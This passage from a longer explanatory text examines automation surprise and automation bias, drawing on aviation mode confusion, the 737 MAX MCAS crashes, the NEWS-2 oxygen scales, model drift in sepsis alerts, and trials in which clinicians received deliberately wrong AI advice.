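Nothing in the aircraft had broken. The computer had followed its rules using an out-of-date entry, much as the home-help score did when Mrs A's assessor recorded one fall instead of two. The crew noticed the problem when the aircraft behaved oddly, rather than from the displays. Woods and Sarter report that pilots generally discover misunderstandings this way, and by then they may have little time to recover.

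### How often pilots are surprised

In the late 1980s, Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still did things that surprised them. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did, and about 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline the same questions and got similar answers. Their percentages are uncertain because only 135 of 887 questionnaires came back, and pilots who had struggled with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

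The descriptions pilots gave with their answers are more useful than the percentages because they show what goes wrong. Pilots sent 54 reports of trouble entering data, 38 of climb and descent calculations they could not follow, and 28 of mode changes they had not commanded. Nine reports concerned data that did not carry over from one page of the computer to another. For instance, a pilot might reduce the cruising speed and find that the aircraft sped up when it began to descend, because the descent page still held the old, higher speed.

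Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine power, and below 64 knots it will push the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, though three of them remembered it when asked directly. One of the four who got it right said he was following standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he didn't disconnect the autothrottle.

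During the approach, the researchers switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols vanished from the display the pilots were watching, and some took several minutes to notice.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route. Most would therefore have passed a test of ordinary competence despite the gaps in their knowledge. Experience on the aircraft helped with some questions but not all. When asked what the autopilot does if a pilot requests too steep a climb, all six trainees answered incorrectly, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots.

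The simulator scenario deliberately concentrated on difficult moments, so it cannot show how often surprises happen on ordinary flights. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts estimate from a later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that each pilot has about three surprises a year, few with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, add that 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and that one damaged the aircraft.

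De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare two explanations of surprise. In the first, pilots come to trust the automation too much and stop checking it, so the remedy is more vigilance. In the second, pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation and revise that understanding only when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, so the remedy is practice with ambiguous situations and automation that is easier to understand.

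| Question about the latest surprise | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did trust in the system change? | 59% said it did not |
| Who or what detected the surprise? | The pilot 89%, a warning system 7%, the other pilot 5% |
| What caused it? (several answers allowed) | System malfunction 63%, wrong manual input 24%, lack of system knowledge 19%, too much trust 12%, poor awareness of the situation 8% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the survey favours the second explanation, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Pilots can report only the surprises that somebody noticed, and they are more likely to remember the ones they noticed themselves. People are also bad at recognising their own complacency. The most common answer, system malfunction, supports the conclusion only because De Boer and Dekker count it as a lack of understanding. Their reason is that cockpit systems seldom fail, which makes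 this a reasonable guess, but the pilots themselves reported malfunctions. The survey does show fairly clearly that surprises are a normal part of skilled work, and that most do no harm because someone notices in time.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a crew has not been told that an automatic system exists. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise more easily at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. The US aviation regulator agreed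 to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

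MCAS acted without a command, it could put the aircraft into a dive, and no display showed that it was active. The pilots could override it with two switches between their seats that cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The day before, a different crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. So the fault was survivable, but only if pilots recognised what kind of problem they had while dealing with other alarms. US accident investigators later found that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions to MCAS had not included those other alarms.

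An override can come too late to help, even if users know about the system, know where the override is and are allowed to use it. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-off switches in March 2019. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

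### When the same action has two meanings

Many automation surprises involve modes, which are states of a system in which the same input or action has different effects. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described mode errors in the early 1980s, when text editors were a common example. Pressing a letter key typed the letter in one mode, but in another it was a command that might delete a line. A mode error requires both a system that responds differently to the same action and a user who has lost track of the mode. The user's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in is called mode confusion.

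On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg after a late change of plan. The pilots could set the descent in two modes, which shared a knob and a small display window. In one mode the number was an angle, so "−3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at that speed. In the other it was a rate in hundreds of feet a minute, so "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

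French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set an angle and were in the wrong mode, but they could not rule out other explanations. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a descent rate. Sarter and Woods describe the same display problem without naming the crash, and point out that "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" look almost the same in the window, although nobody would confuse them in speech. NarxCare's "OOO" for missing data and "000" for no recorded exposure are just as easy to confuse.

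Modes are harder to follow when they change as a side effect of something else. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of another A320 at Bangalore, which killed 92 people. The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits the crew have set. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot did this, probably without realising how close he was, so a normally harmless action set the engines to idle. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened.

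Australia's home-care override button, which assessors may use for only some kinds of care, is a mode problem too.

### A test for whether the user's picture is good enough

People who use a complicated system don't remember all of it, and they don't need to. A driver can manage an automatic gearbox without knowing which gear it is in. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) gives a method for checking whether a user's simplified picture of a system leaves out too much. The method compares a description of the machine, which lists its states and the events that move it between them, with a simpler description of the same kind showing what the user believes. It also needs a list of the differences between states that matter to the user's task.

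The simpler description is adequate if it always correctly predicts which task-relevant state the machine is in and which one it will enter next. It can fail in three ways. The user may believe the machine is in one such state when it is in another, may not know about a change the machine can make, or may expect a change the machine cannot make.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes one of the altitude errors made by crews flying DC-9 and MD-88 simulators in a NASA study. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed "altitude capture", which makes the autopilot level off at the chosen height. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture setting, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb.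 This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and, with capture disarmed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The table gives the relevant part of the state diagram, with what a reasonable pilot would expect at each step.

| State of the autopilot | Event | Next state | What the pilot expects |
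|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, capture armed | Pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing, capture armed | A climb that stops at 5,000 feet |
| Climbing, capture armed | Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Levelling off, capture disarmed | A climb that stops at 5,000 feet |
| Levelling off, capture disarmed | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Holding 5,000 feet | Level flight at 5,000 feet |
| Levelling off, capture disarmed | Pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing, capture disarmed | A climb that stops at 5,000 feet |

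The pilot treats "climbing" and "levelling off" as the same state. This is harmless until the pilot changes the climb rate. The aircraft will then stop at 5,000 feet if it was in one state but not if it was in the other. A simplified picture can safely merge two states only if every event has the same result for the task in both. The captain was also mistaken about what had gone wrong. The capture setting had armed, but the autopilot later disarmed it, and the only sign was that a small window on the display had gone blank.

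Rushby found the fault with model checking, in which a computer searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. He described the autopilot with four pitch modes, which govern how the aircraft climbs, and a capture setting that was on or off. The imagined pilot either believed or didn't believe that the aircraft would stop at the chosen height. There are at most 16 combinations of these values. The rule was that the pilot's belief must match what the autopilot would do, and three events are enough to break it: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears that height, and the pilot selects a new climb mode.

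A test crew in a simulator can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while the computer tries them all. However, somebody has to guess what users believe. Rushby argues that a plausible guess, based for example on training material, is good enough for finding designs that are likely to cause errors. He says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot, so it demonstrates the method and is not a finding about the MD-88.

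The method suits scores that work from a published table. The Australian home-care rules have 49 possible functional independence scores, 37 needs met scores and a yes-or-no test, which gives 3,626 combinations. A computer could instantly check whether a person who manages less well ever gets a lower class. The published table passes that check, but an assessor might well also expect someone who loses most of their help at home to get more funding, and the table fails that check, as it did for Mr B.

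Predictive models usually have too many possible inputs to test them all, but researchers can run many simulated patients through them and look for results that break an obvious rule. Attia, Rowe and colleagues found the cancer fault in the UK liver score this way.

### The two oxygen scales of NEWS-2

NEWS-2, the 2017 version of the National Early Warning Score, is one of the most widely used clinical scores, and it has two modes. These are separate scales for the level of oxygen in the blood, and a patient's score can depend heavily on which one is in use. Scale 1 is for most patients and adds points only for low oxygen. Scale 2 is for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which the lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide. This condition often affects people with severe chronic lung disease. Too much supplementary oxygen can make these patients' carbon dioxide rise dangerously,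 so doctors usually aim for a saturation of 88% to 92%, and Scale 2 adds points when a patient on oxygen goes above that range.

The official chart from the Royal College of Physicians gives these points:

| Oxygen saturation | Scale 1 | Scale 2, on room air | Scale 2, on oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% or less | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 84–85% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 86–87% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 88–91% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 92% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
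| 93% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 94% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 96% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 97% or more | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A saturation of 90% on room air scores 3 on Scale 1 and 0 on Scale 2, while 97% on oxygen scores 0 on Scale 1 and 3 on Scale 2. For a patient on oxygen, the two scales give the same score only at 94% and at 83% or below.

Suppose Mr F has severe lung disease and retains carbon dioxide. He is on oxygen, his saturation is 97%, and his other measurements are normal. On Scale 2 he scores 3 for the saturation and 2 for being on oxygen, a total of 5, which should prompt an urgent review. If his chart is set to Scale 1, he scores only 2, which doesn't prompt one, although the oxygen may be harming him. If his saturation then falls to 90%, which is where his doctors want it, he scores 3 points for saturation on Scale 1. A nurse who responds by turning up the oxygen increases the danger.

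The opposite mistake is to leave a patient with pneumonia but otherwise healthy lungs on Scale 2. With an oxygen saturation of 90% on room air, she scores 0 for that measurement instead of 3, and a single score of 3 would have been enough to prompt a review.

NEWS-2 fails Degani and Heymann's test for anyone who relies on a single rule, such as "the lower the oxygen, the higher the score". That rule works on Scale 1 but is backwards for Mr F when he is on oxygen with a saturation above 92%. Staff need to know which scale applies, and on many wards one person chooses it and others depend on the choice. Under the guidance, a qualified clinician should decide to use Scale 2 and write the decision in the patient's notes. A nurse may record the measurements two days later, and a night doctor may see only the total. Sarter and Woods warn of this arrangement in cockpits, where one person can lose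 track of what another has set.

A large study of hospital records suggests that giving Scale 2 to every patient who might need it makes the score slightly worse at predicting death. Pimentel and colleagues (2019) compared the old score with NEWS-2 on 251,266 admissions to five English hospitals. They measured how well each score separated patients who died within 24 hours from those who did not, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. Among the 48,898 admissions in which the patient's diagnosis suggested a risk of hypercapnic failure, the old score reached 0.881 and NEWS-2 with Scale 2 reached 0.860.

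The gap was the same size, 0.862 against 0.841, in the 1,394 admissions with documented hypercapnic failure, for whom Scale 2 is intended. The difference could be due to chance in a group this small, but there is no sign that Scale 2 predicts death better, even in the right patients. Scale 2 may still be useful, because it is partly meant to stop staff from giving too much oxygen, which a comparison of predictions cannot measure. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from the records, so their study cannot show how often nurses and doctors choose the wrong scale.

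### When the same patient gets a different score

A score can also surprise its users because something has changed since they learned how it behaves. The patients may change, or the way staff record their data, while the model stays the same, which statisticians call drift. Or someone may change the model, the software around it or a code it depends on.

COVID-19 caused an unusually sudden drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. When the pandemic reached the hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

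Alerts increased although nobody had edited the model. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so healthier patients stayed away, and many of those who remained had fevers and fast breathing from COVID-19, which did not exist when Epic built the model. Some of the extra alerts were surely right, because COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, but the study counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. Even so, a nurse who had learned in January roughly what an alert meant could no longer rely on that in April. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that month, according to Finlayson and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

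The staff at those hospitals could hardly miss the excess alerts, but it is much harder to notice when alerts stop. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright and colleagues (2016) investigated several failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid of patients who took amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage it. Someone changed the drug's internal code in another part of the software, the alert stopped appearing for those patients, and nobody noticed for years. The researchers also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals, and 27 of 29 reported at least one malfunction of this general kind.

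A model can also become less accurate because it worked. Suppose a model correctly warns that certain patients are likely to die, and staff treat them early and save them. The hospital's records now contain many patients with dangerous signs who survived. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it will rate the same signs as less dangerous. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospital systems. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity was 9% to 39% lower when it was set to catch the same share of deaths. Real losses would depend on how often staff acted on the warnings and how well the treatment worked, but the simulations show that regularly retraining a model to correct drift can make it less accurate.

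Checking a model's average accuracy may not reveal drift either. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived. Tests that compared the images detected the change, but the model's overall accuracy hardly moved. A stable average can hide worse results for a small group of patients, and users would most need a warning about those patients.

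Pilots have had trouble with software versions too. During Sarter and Woods' survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight computer's software, and each required a different format for entering certain altitude restrictions. When a pilot used the wrong format, the computer displayed "Invalid Entry" without identifying the error. This happened most often when pilots were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to an aircraft breaking its altitude limits.

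A change to a binding score takes effect for each patient whether or not anyone understands it, whereas a user who suspects that the software behind an advisory score has changed can ignore the score for a while. The untested change to the UK liver scheme in September 2019 lasted eight days. In Arkansas, Tammy Dobbs lost care hours although her condition had not improved. An assessor who sees such a result needs to know whether the person, the answers or the rule changed, but she cannot tell if the score is printed without a version or a date.

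### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

The captain in the NASA simulator learned within seconds that the aircraft was not leveling off at 5,000 feet. Because aircraft respond quickly and visibly, pilots discover most of their misunderstandings and learn something about the machine from each one.

Users of clinical scores get slower feedback, and often none. A nurse may know within a day or so whether a patient with a sepsis alert had an infection. But if Mrs A falls because nobody was there to help her to the bathroom, the assessor who set her hours will probably never hear about it. If he does, he cannot tell whether more hours would have prevented the fall. A practitioner who refuses opioids to a patient with a high Narx Score does not see how the patient manages at home.

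If pilots stop reporting surprises, the automation has probably become easier to understand. But assessors may report no surprises either because the score is good or because they never see what happens to the people it gets wrong. Surveys like the Dutch one would therefore badly underestimate the problem in home care.

Acting on a score can also hide its errors. If a model wrongly rates a patient as in danger and staff treat her, her recovery looks like a success. If an insurer stops paying on the day a model predicted a patient would be ready to leave, he leaves that day and the prediction looks accurate.

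Pilots have further advantages. They train for weeks on a single type of aircraft and return to the simulator regularly to practise failures. After a crash, independent investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find. Unlike assessors with a binding score, most pilots who are surprised by the automation can also switch it off and fly by hand. A crew in Sarter and Woods' survey did this when they could not get the autopilot out of approach mode.

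The Lion Air crew had only minutes, with alarms sounding, while an assessor using a score can usually take an hour to check the answers or telephone the client's daughter before the result takes effect. Lack of time therefore explains less of the difficulty than it does in a cockpit, at least outside emergency departments. Understanding better how the score works would help assessors use that hour, but they also need to hear what happened to earlier clients, including those the score placed in a low class who never complained.

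## How well clinicians notice a wrong score

Hearing about earlier clients would teach assessors where a score tends to go wrong, but they would still have to spot the error in each new case. A law that let Mr B's assessor override his home-care class would help him only if she realised that class 4 was too low. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and measuring how much worse their decisions become.

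### Following a wrong result and missing what it left out

Automation bias can lead a clinician both to follow a wrong result and to miss what it left out, even with a single patient. Suppose Mrs G arrives at hospital short of breath because her heart is failing, and a model rates pneumonia as likely and heart failure as unlikely. If her doctor follows the model, he gives her antibiotics she doesn't need and omits the diuretics she needs to clear excess fluid. A colleague who reads her chart might question the antibiotics, but nothing on the chart draws attention to the missing diuretics.

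### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial that tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

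*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given flawed recommendations made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

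Those averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed group still got about 62% of the other three right, so wrong advice misled these doctors often but not most of the time. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed recommendations left doctors worse off than no recommendations.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did measure what clinicians do unaided. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition Mrs G has. Much like a clinical score, the model rated pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning the patient probably had the disease. Each clinician worked through three cases without the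 model and then six with it, and in three of those six at least one rating was likely to mislead.

Half the clinicians saw every rating. For the other half, the researchers hid the misleading ratings and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the rating was misleading. (About 11% of these ratings were in fact correct, because the researchers wanted to imitate an imperfect filter.)

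| Treatment decisions | No model | Misleading ratings shown | Misleading ratings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Misleading ratings led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to miss more treatment that patients needed. Hiding these ratings stopped the unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the model might still indicate that the patient had the condition. The researchers suggest that clinicians took a missing rating as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the ratings still on the screen made the other diseases come to mind more easily.

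Tiredness probably explains little of the decline, even though the cases without the model always came first. Clinicians from whom the misleading ratings were hidden were just as far into the survey, and they gave no more unnecessary treatment than at the start. When clinicians saw misleading ratings, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than doctors, and by 10 points among doctors. The study was too small to test that difference formally.

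Two other recent studies fit this pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They felt slightly more confident with the tool on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right. An assessor may therefore feel sure of a result only because they saw it before making their own judgment.

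### Earlier experiments, and whether they exaggerate

The largest effect comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

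| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But as in the Qazi trial, the comparison is with how they did when the suggestion was correct. Some of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped, and nobody measured how these radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

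People defer to other people as well as to machines. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors human-written advice and labelled some of it as AI-generated. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the doctors significantly less accurate regardless of its label. Replacing a score with a colleague's opinion would not remove the problem.

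Some researchers doubt that the laboratory figures carry over to real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by working faster. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. This objection applies less to the trials by Qazi and Jabbour, in which clinicians treated or diagnosed clinical cases, although no patient could be harmed in those trials either.

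Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object that experiments usually make clinicians accept or reject a single answer. On a real ward, a doctor given a wrong suggestion might order another test, which could reveal the error. The objection is fair for diagnosis, since Mrs G's doctor can give antibiotics tonight and reconsider in the morning. It applies less to a score that fixes a funding level, because an assessor has no equivalent of a follow-up test once the result has taken effect.

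### What makes errors harder to notice

Experiments have not consistently shown that busy people check less, although they presumably do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The evidence on effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when a result is harder to confirm independently. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who thought a sepsis alert was wrong, faced both obstacles, since she said she needed a doctor's approval to dismiss the alert and only a blood test could settle the question.

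Errors are probably also easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Someone who has accepted 200 correct scores in a row has similar reasons to stop looking carefully, although looking for a machine's rare mistake is a different task from looking for a rare object. In the mammography experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Qazi trial half the recommendations were. Experiments with so many errors may make people look more alert than they would be with a score that is nearly always right.

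The third condition is that clinicians have not assessed the patient independently. Participants in the X-ray study formed their own view before they saw any feedback, which may be one reason why wrong feedback lowered their performance by only about five points. The tasks and people differed too much for a firm comparison. *Source-Dependent Deference* also cites older research in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught when reading alone.

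The assessor who interviews Mrs A can see the bruises from her second fall, but a delegate who later checks the form sees only one fall recorded and arrives at the same five hours as the software. The Australian Ombudsman's proposal to let delegates override the software would therefore depend on assessors writing down what the scored answers leave out.

### What explanations do and don't improve

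An obvious remedy is for the software to show how it reached a result, so that users can spot bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a separate experiment with 457 clinicians, again using cases of respiratory failure. Every clinician saw ratings from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of coloured maps over the chest X-ray, showing which areas had influenced the rating.

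| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

For the biased model, the maps highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have revealed the fault. Yet they improved accuracy by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Another, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviews 57 studies and mentions two in which explanations or better integration into people's work did not change how much they relied on the system.

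A map of this kind shows where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has the hard part of deciding whether that evidence supports the conclusion. A score that adds up points is easier to explain usefully. If the printout for Mrs A listed "falls this year: one", her daughter could see the mistake without knowing any statistics. An explanation like that would help people find wrong data, but it wouldn't help them judge whether falls were given the right number of points.

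Direct warnings may work better than explanations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial in June 2026 in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average of three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

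The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. If the traffic light caused most of the effect, other software was detecting the errors and the doctors had not become better at noticing them. That could still help patients, provided the checking models don't share the original mistake. In Mrs A's case they would share it, because any model given one fall as input would confirm the five hours.

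### When a fault gave child-welfare staff the wrong scores

Better evidence about real work comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, computed from public records, for the risk that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the score for being taken into care was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

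For more than a year, a software fault made some database searches return zeros, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The county disclosed the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. They did much better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

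This is encouraging, but staff still followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels. Some of those cases may have deserved an investigation anyway, because a caller can report something alarming about a family with an unremarkable record. Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Below the top range of scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high.

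The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about the adults had changed as the case developed, not because of the fault. If staff already knew that information from the call, their decisions would match the recalculated scores better even if they hadn't noticed anything wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had little effect.

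Staff may have given the score limited weight and judged the case on everything else they knew, without ever thinking that a particular score was wrong. Their decisions followed the score more closely after the launch than before, so they didn't ignore it. But among the families who should have had a mandatory label, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, which suggests that their other information outweighed the score entirely in those cases.

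De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons. The staff heard the call, which the software did not use. They also had time to open the county's records and see the history that the fault had removed. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They could also override the score, though in the highest-risk cases they needed a supervisor's agreement.

The software displayed no explanation, and it is hard to say whether one would have helped. A list of the inputs might have revealed the zeros, but it might also have led staff to think they didn't need to open the original records, which contained the correct history.

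Australian home-care assessors have some of the same advantages, although they cannot override the algorithm's result. They spend time with clients and hear about problems such as trouble with stairs or missed meals, and many of them assessed people before the algorithm became binding.

### Whether the skill lasts

The hotline staff had learned the job without a score, and people who start with one may never develop the same judgement. Experienced people might lose theirs. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

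Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then on for some days and off for others, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

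Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by the science press service Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the study was observational, and something other than the software may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the software over the same months.

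Another possible explanation is that the doctors missed more because they were rushed or tired. The paper reports 795 eligible examinations in the first period and at least 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software on, so the doctors may have been working nearly twice as fast. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the growths that matter most, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these were too rare to rule out a modest decline.

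A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. It counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the earlier study.

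| Patients with a polyp found | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had help. Their later rate without help also looks higher than their first, but after adjustment for differences between patients there was almost no change, so they had neither learned to find more on their own nor become worse.

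The Norwegian trial weakens the case that deskilling occurs but does not disprove it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The arrangements also differed, because the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without the software and may have relaxed on the days without it. The Norwegians gave it up completely and knew that nothing would catch what they missed.

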